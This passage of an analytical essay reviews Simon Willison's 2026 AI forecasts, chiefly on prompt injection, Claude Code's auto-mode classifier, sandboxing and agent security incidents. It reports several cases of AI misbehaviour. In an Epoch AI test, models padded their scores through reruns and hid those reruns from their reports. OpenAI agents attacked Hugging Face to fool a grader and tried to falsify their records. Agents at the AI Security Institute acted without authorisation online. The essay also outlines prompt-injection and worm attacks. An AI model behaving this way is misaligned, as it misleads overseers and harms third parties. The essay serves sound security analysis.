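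He has already given up one such belief. In August he asked two models to make games, and the results were dull after a minute or two. In a September talk he reassured his audience that designing a fun game still seemed to need a human. Then he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make his strategy game "a LOT more fun". It spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, and by morning he found it deeply entertaining. This doesn't prove that engineering judgment will also stop needing a human, since a player can tell within minutes whether a game is fun, while a poor design decision may take years to show. But he has been surprised so often in this field that his "I have trouble imagining" is weak evidence.

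Many programmers do not share Willison's cheerfulness. He uses the name "Deep Blue", also the name of the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, for a "psychological ennui leading into existential dread" among software developers. He quotes the programmer Jeremy Scheff, who described the old job as being paid to solve tricky logic puzzles that most people couldn't. Willison agrees that typing out code was many people's favorite part of the work. His argument that engineers will keep their jobs offers these programmers little comfort, because they miss solving the puzzles. In the November interview, he said that mathematicians were worse off.

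Willison told Rachitsky that he was in a state of "AI mania", his term for getting carried away building things one doesn't need.

### Is AI already improving itself?

Willison's index to the November episode includes the entry "Recursive self-improvement is already happening". The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". In this strong sense, AI does the research and each generation builds the next. People also use "recursive self-improvement" in a much weaker sense, to mean that AI helps engineers build AI faster.

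The weaker claim has good support. Anthropic reported in May that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products and systems. METR, which had run the trials of developer productivity, then spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the contributions are additive, the pace without AI assistance would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

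That estimate is uncertain because the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said the redacted details could help competitors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, noted that Anthropic had commissioned the work and was about to sell shares to the public. He also asked what the "self" in self-improvement is supposed to be; in the process METR examined, it is a company of people and machines.

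The best test of the strong claim is *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. The researchers gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked each to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after the researchers allowed for its slower training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

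Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained), and GPT-5.6 Sol left the reruns out of its report. A person would therefore have to check all of such a model's research. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still fell short of its results, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult for them.

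The test covers a single invention, which Epoch AI chose because it had worked. Many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to match it. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast, and they plan to repeat the test, but they conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D". *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and criticizes most benchmarks for covering only narrow tasks with results that are easy to verify. Willison's account of reinforcement learning suggests that AI would make the most progress on such tasks.

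Willison's claim is therefore right in the weaker sense but so far wrong in the stronger one. Lambert (2026) had taken a position between the two in March, arguing in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a sudden takeoff.

A related entry in the index is "Agents don't have agency". In April, Willison said that AI could never have agency because it lacks human motivations, and he advised worried engineers to invest in their own agency. His claim is nearly true by definition if agency means having human motives, but it is less useful for predicting what an agent will do once someone gives it a goal. In June he asked Claude Fable 5 to help fix a display glitch in a browser, and it built its own screenshot tool and a small server to collect error reports. He called it "relentlessly proactive". As far as anyone knows, Epoch AI's models had no ambitions of their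 own either, but they still padded their scores in ways nobody had asked for.

### "Coding is solved"

Rachitsky had used the phrase in the title of an earlier interview, with the head of Claude Code. *Coding is NOT solved*, by the engineer Alex Ewerlöf (2026), attacked it in September, two months before Willison's episode came out. Ewerlöf uses coding agents and builds products on language models. He argued that writing software was never the main expense, because most of the cost lies in keeping it reliable, secure and fast for years. He also doubted that models could yet be trusted even to make a program do what its owner wanted. He wrote that an agent keeps revising its code until the errors stop, but that some of them may only be hidden.

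Ewerlöf agrees with Willison on much of this. Both think people can skip reading the code of personal tools and prototypes, and both say that an AI can't be accountable for its mistakes. Willison's answer about engineers contradicts the episode's title, since he named only typing as a skill in decline.

Ewerlöf and Willison disagree about whether engineers can take responsibility for code they don't understand. Ewerlöf says they can't, at least where a mistake could kill people or lose a great deal of money, as in medicine, finance and aviation. He thinks how much of the code they read should depend on how much damage a failure could do and how quickly someone would notice it. Willison implies, with his image-resizing comparison, that good documentation and a good track record can be enough. He is probably right about simple web services. But he mostly works on his own open-source tools,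 so he has offered no comparable experience with the systems Ewerlöf has in mind.

Ewerlöf's essay also shows that good LLM code had not become undeniable, as the January forecast said it would. He wrote that people who think LLMs can write decent code don't understand how code works, and readers of the programmers' forum Hacker News voted the essay to second place. Willison was right about the more important point, that agents could now write most of the code in serious projects. In three weeks that November, he used Claude Fable 5.2 to put out three releases of Datasette and five of LLM, with fixes and features he had been putting off for years. By his own test, whether people have used the software for months, it is too early to know how good these releases are.

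## The security disaster he forecast for 2026, and his change of mind on prompt injection

Willison has forecast a major prompt injection attack so often that he jokes about it. In an episode of Screaming in the Cloud recorded in May 2025 and released that August, he was "very confident" that a headline-grabbing breach would happen within six months. None did, and by January 2026 he was admitting that he makes this prediction every six months "and every six months it doesn't happen".

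He repeated the forecast on the Oxide and Friends predictions episode of 6 January, but extended the deadline and narrowed it to coding agents. He said there would be a "Challenger disaster" for their security within a year. He pointed out that many people, himself included, let these agents do almost anything on their computers. The worst case he could picture was a worm. An injected instruction would take over one developer's agent and add itself to the software packages that developer publishes, spreading to everyone who installs them.

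### Why Challenger?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights. Those flights had landed safely, so managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied her idea to AI in an essay that Oxide and Friends' *predictions 2026* lists beside Willison's forecast. Willison (2026) quotes its main complaint, that companies treat language model output as reliable even though the models don't consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Each time nothing goes wrong, the companies check a little less. Rehberger says they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust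 security". Willison recognized the habit in himself. Whenever he ran an agent without restrictions and it didn't wipe his computer, he thought "oh, it's fine".

The comparison is imperfect because a safe record is weaker evidence for a coding agent than it was for the shuttle. Every shuttle launch tested the seals, so each safe landing was at least weak evidence that they would hold, but a coding agent can run safely for a year because nobody has attacked it. Willison had explained the lack of attacks in much the same way in 2025.

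But the argument is also hard to refute, because a year without a disaster is equally consistent with people growing careless and with the danger having been overstated. The forecast can be tested only because it has a deadline.

### The sandboxing forecast

In the same episode Willison predicted that 2026 would be the year "we're finally going to solve sandboxing". This is in tension with his forecast of a security disaster, since good sandboxes would limit what a hijacked agent could do. He thought it crazy that he still installed strangers' code that could steal his data or delete his files. The technology already existed, in containers and in WebAssembly, a format for running code in isolation, but in his view there was not yet a way to make it easy to use.

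That difficulty persisted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure it for each new capability. In September, in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) graded his forecast by counting talks at the conference where he was speaking. Around 40 of the 277 sessions touched on sandboxing or agent security, so "we're at least putting a lot of effort into that". That was a generous measure, because he had forecast that the problem would be solved. In mid-November he was still experimenting with new sandboxes of his own.

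Fixed rules can also have gaps. In July Ayush Paul found one in the rules limiting which web addresses Claude's chat product could open, and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the feature responsible. Willison had admired the original design, and the episode shows why he still prefers such rules. Once the developer closes a gap, no attacker can use it, whereas better training only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

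### Unconvinced in March, impressed in June

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026. Until then, a user who wanted to work without a sandbox had to either approve commands and file changes one by one or switch off the approval requests. Users approved 93 percent of these requests. In auto mode a second model, the classifier, reviews the conversation before an action runs. It blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, that involve computers it doesn't recognize as trusted, or that seem to come from hostile text in a file or web page.

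Willison remained "unconvinced by prompt injection protections that rely on AI", because they don't behave the same way every time. He had made the same argument in 2023 against filters that work most of the time. He also noticed that auto mode let an agent install any package already on a project's list, so it would have missed attacks like one that morning, when someone had tampered with the widely used package LiteLLM.

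In April Willison had not changed his mind. In his notes for their first interview, Rachitsky called prompt injection "an unsolved security problem" that would probably lead to an AI equivalent of the Challenger disaster. In May, when Google announced Gemini Spark, an assistant that connects to Gmail and other Google services, Willison said it could be a "top candidate" for that disaster unless Google had made it completely secure.

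He was much happier in early June with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. A way to send data out is one of the three parts of his lethal trifecta, and the mode restricts it without relying on an AI's judgment. Injected instructions can still reach the model. He added that the mode's existence implied that ChatGPT's default settings did not give robust protection.

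Later that month, a public challenge surprised Willison. Fernando Irarrázaval had set up a test copy of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with a secret in its files, and invited strangers to extract the secret by email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, but nobody got it. The attempts cost Irarrázaval $500 in model usage, and Google suspended the account because it received so much email. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model several months old, with a short list of rules against revealing credentials or obeying commands in emails.

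In 2023 Willison said he had never seen a system prompt that could withstand enough trickery. Now he wrote that the labs' training appeared to make these attacks "much harder to pull off", which matched his own experience. He still advised against any production system in which an attack could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out that a more sophisticated attacker could succeed. The challenge also tested only one kind of harm in one setup, and the owner of that setup had written rules against that harm.

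### Anthropic's evidence in August

On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users were by then approving 97 percent of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. To measure carelessness, somebody has to plant a harmful request and see whether users approve it.

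Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid developers who did not know what it was testing. Partway through each session, the study's software replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the developers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The paid developers may have had less to lose than developers working on their own machines, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to click OK all day, but pointed out that it would still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

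The study measured dangerous commands in general. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against prompt injection in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. With auto mode on, three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) withstood all 720 attempts. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

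If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest success rate reasonably consistent with *n* straight failures. For 720 attempts, that rate is about 0.4 percent. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but at 0.4 percent an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have a roughly 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

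The attempts were probably not independent, though. Each scenario had ten attempts on average, and a model that resists a trick once tends to resist it again. If the repeats add no information, the test amounts to 72 trials, and the same formula gives an upper limit of about 4 percent. The right figure lies between the two.

Neither limit applies to an attacker who studies the defense and adapts. Such attackers defeated most of the twelve defenses in the October 2025 study, even though the published results for those defenses had been similarly reassuring. Trajectory Labs' result is good evidence about the kinds of attacks it tried. Auto mode may well hold up better than those twelve did, but showing this would take testers who could keep revising their attacks.

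Willison wrote that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code's users, and that he would be glad if his Challenger forecast turned out wrong, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He was particularly worried about a malicious package with ordinary-looking setup instructions, and could not see how any version of auto mode would protect against one.

### The case against a solution

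Later in August Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode with Opus 5. He said it worked 80 percent of the time. Willison at first presented it as evidence against Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Three days later, after a reader objected, he added that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. He called it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings cause the harm.

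The correction means that Rehberger's attack is not evidence on the narrow question of whether models still follow instructions in strangers' text. This matters much less to someone whose computer has been compromised. Auto mode is meant to stop harmful actions from any cause, and Willison agreed with Rehberger that an agent at risk of attack should run unattended only in a sandbox with restricted network access.

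Chat software labels each piece of text as the developer's instructions, the user's message or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a June paper by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that models rely more on the style of a text than on its label. Hostile text that reads like a model's own reasoning can therefore gain some of the authority of that reasoning. When the researchers reworded such text to change its style but not its meaning, the average success rate of their attacks fell from 61 to 10 percent.

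This helps to explain the weakness Willison described in 2023. Labels exist, but the model doesn't treat them as a firm boundary. The researchers expect defense to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" until models can truly tell who wrote what. Willison's example, a 61 percent success rate, comes from testing gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, on the researchers' own dataset, and it does not carry over to Opus 5 behind a classifier. The paper gives a reason to expect new vulnerabilities but doesn't show how hard they will be to find.

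Other security specialists were more pessimistic than Willison. In June, Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. Eleven days after auto mode became the default, the podcast Security Now released an episode about the research on roles, TWiT's *Tokens in the Stream* (2026), which described the problem as possibly unsolvable.

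### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The attack involved no prompt injection by an outsider. Two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated. Newton (2026) explains in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that the agents could already work out the answers to the test. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had got the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how to fool the program. The agents also tried to falsify records of what they had done.

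Days later the UK government's AI Security Institute had its own incident. It had given agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. The agents took unauthorized action on the live internet 19 times in 122 test runs. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real harm. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and planned a prompt injection against other coding agents.

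Willison (2026) discussed the accidental attacks on Oxide and Friends on 27 July, just before Anthropic disclosed an incident involving its own models, and he discussed Hugging Face again with Rachitsky in November. In a post written between the two conversations, he concluded that because models had proved so good at getting through firewalls when they trusted their instructions, he would work harder to keep agents away from any data or tools that could do damage. He was surprised that nobody had restricted the network access of the institute's agents, though what the agents did hadn't surprised him, given their settings.

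His forecast was about outsiders hijacking coding agents, so these incidents don't fulfil it. But they make the test results less reassuring, because a human attacker gets tired or bored after a few hundred failures and an agent may not.

### Did the forecast fail?

Willison said in September that the exact disaster he had predicted, in which hijacked coding agents would cause economic damage, "hasn't really played out". In his index to the November interview, he called it "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen". He conceded this a few weeks before the prediction's deadline, which is early January 2027.

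The closest event to the disaster Willison forecast was a limited attack early in 2026 on Cline, which makes a coding agent. Cline used an AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could file. The researcher Adnan Khan had warned the company that a prompt injection in a report could give an attacker access to its release system. Cline was slow to act, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorized version of its software. That version installed OpenClaw on users' machines but did nothing more harmful.

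The Cline attack closely resembles the kind Willison described in January, in which a hijacked agent leads to a tainted package that reaches other developers. But it didn't spread by itself, and the damage was small only because the attacker chose to do so little. In Willison's analogy, it is like one of the earlier shuttle flights that landed with damaged seals.

Other cases also fall short of the disaster Willison forecast. In July Håkon Måløy showed that a prompt injection worm is possible, using hidden instructions that copy themselves from one Word document to another through Microsoft's Copilot, but this was only a researcher's demonstration. Hackers did take over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot for access. Willison thought this hardly counted as prompt injection, since Meta had given the bot a power it should never have had. In late October Mowshowitz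 (2026) observed in *AI #192* that security researchers were behind most of the important hacks in that autumn's wider wave, which was why there had been no major damage. He thought, though, that the world was "playing on borrowed time".

The forecast identified the right route of attack but overestimated the scale, which was the point of calling it a Challenger disaster. A catastrophe in 2027 would not vindicate it or the six-month forecasts before it, because anyone who predicts the same event often enough will eventually be right. The miss is also informative because attackers' incentives had changed. In 2025 Willison could say that they had little to gain, but during 2026 coding agents spread through professional software development, and attackers had far more reason to try. Better defenses are one plausible explanation for why no disaster on that scale followed, though criminals may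 also have had easier ways to steal.

### What he thought by November

The account of Willison's change of mind comes from the episode notes of 29 November. There the host, Rachitsky, promises in his own words to explain why Willison "now thinks prompt injection may be solved, which he'd thought was impossible". According to Willison's index, this discussion lasts about five minutes. The notes also link to Rehberger's essay on the normalization of deviance.

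Whether he is right depends on what "solved" means. In 2023 he wanted a vendor to prove that no attack could get through. Nothing published in 2026 comes close to such a proof, and the work on role confusion suggests that the underlying weakness remains. A looser standard is that attacks on a well-defended product fail so reliably that most criminals give up. The 6,000 emails and the 720 attempts support this for Anthropic's models, and for Claude Code in particular.

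The looser standard is sensible for many purposes, and people accept it for house locks. It suits an assistant with access to one person's calendar better than one that can empty a company's bank account. His old objection that attackers can share whatever works still applies.

Willison's own habits had changed less than the notes suggest. In the month of the interview, he described new external sandboxes for coding agents, meant to limit the damage from "a mistake or prompt injection attack". He was thinking mainly of models that run on his own computer, which lack Anthropic's classifier.
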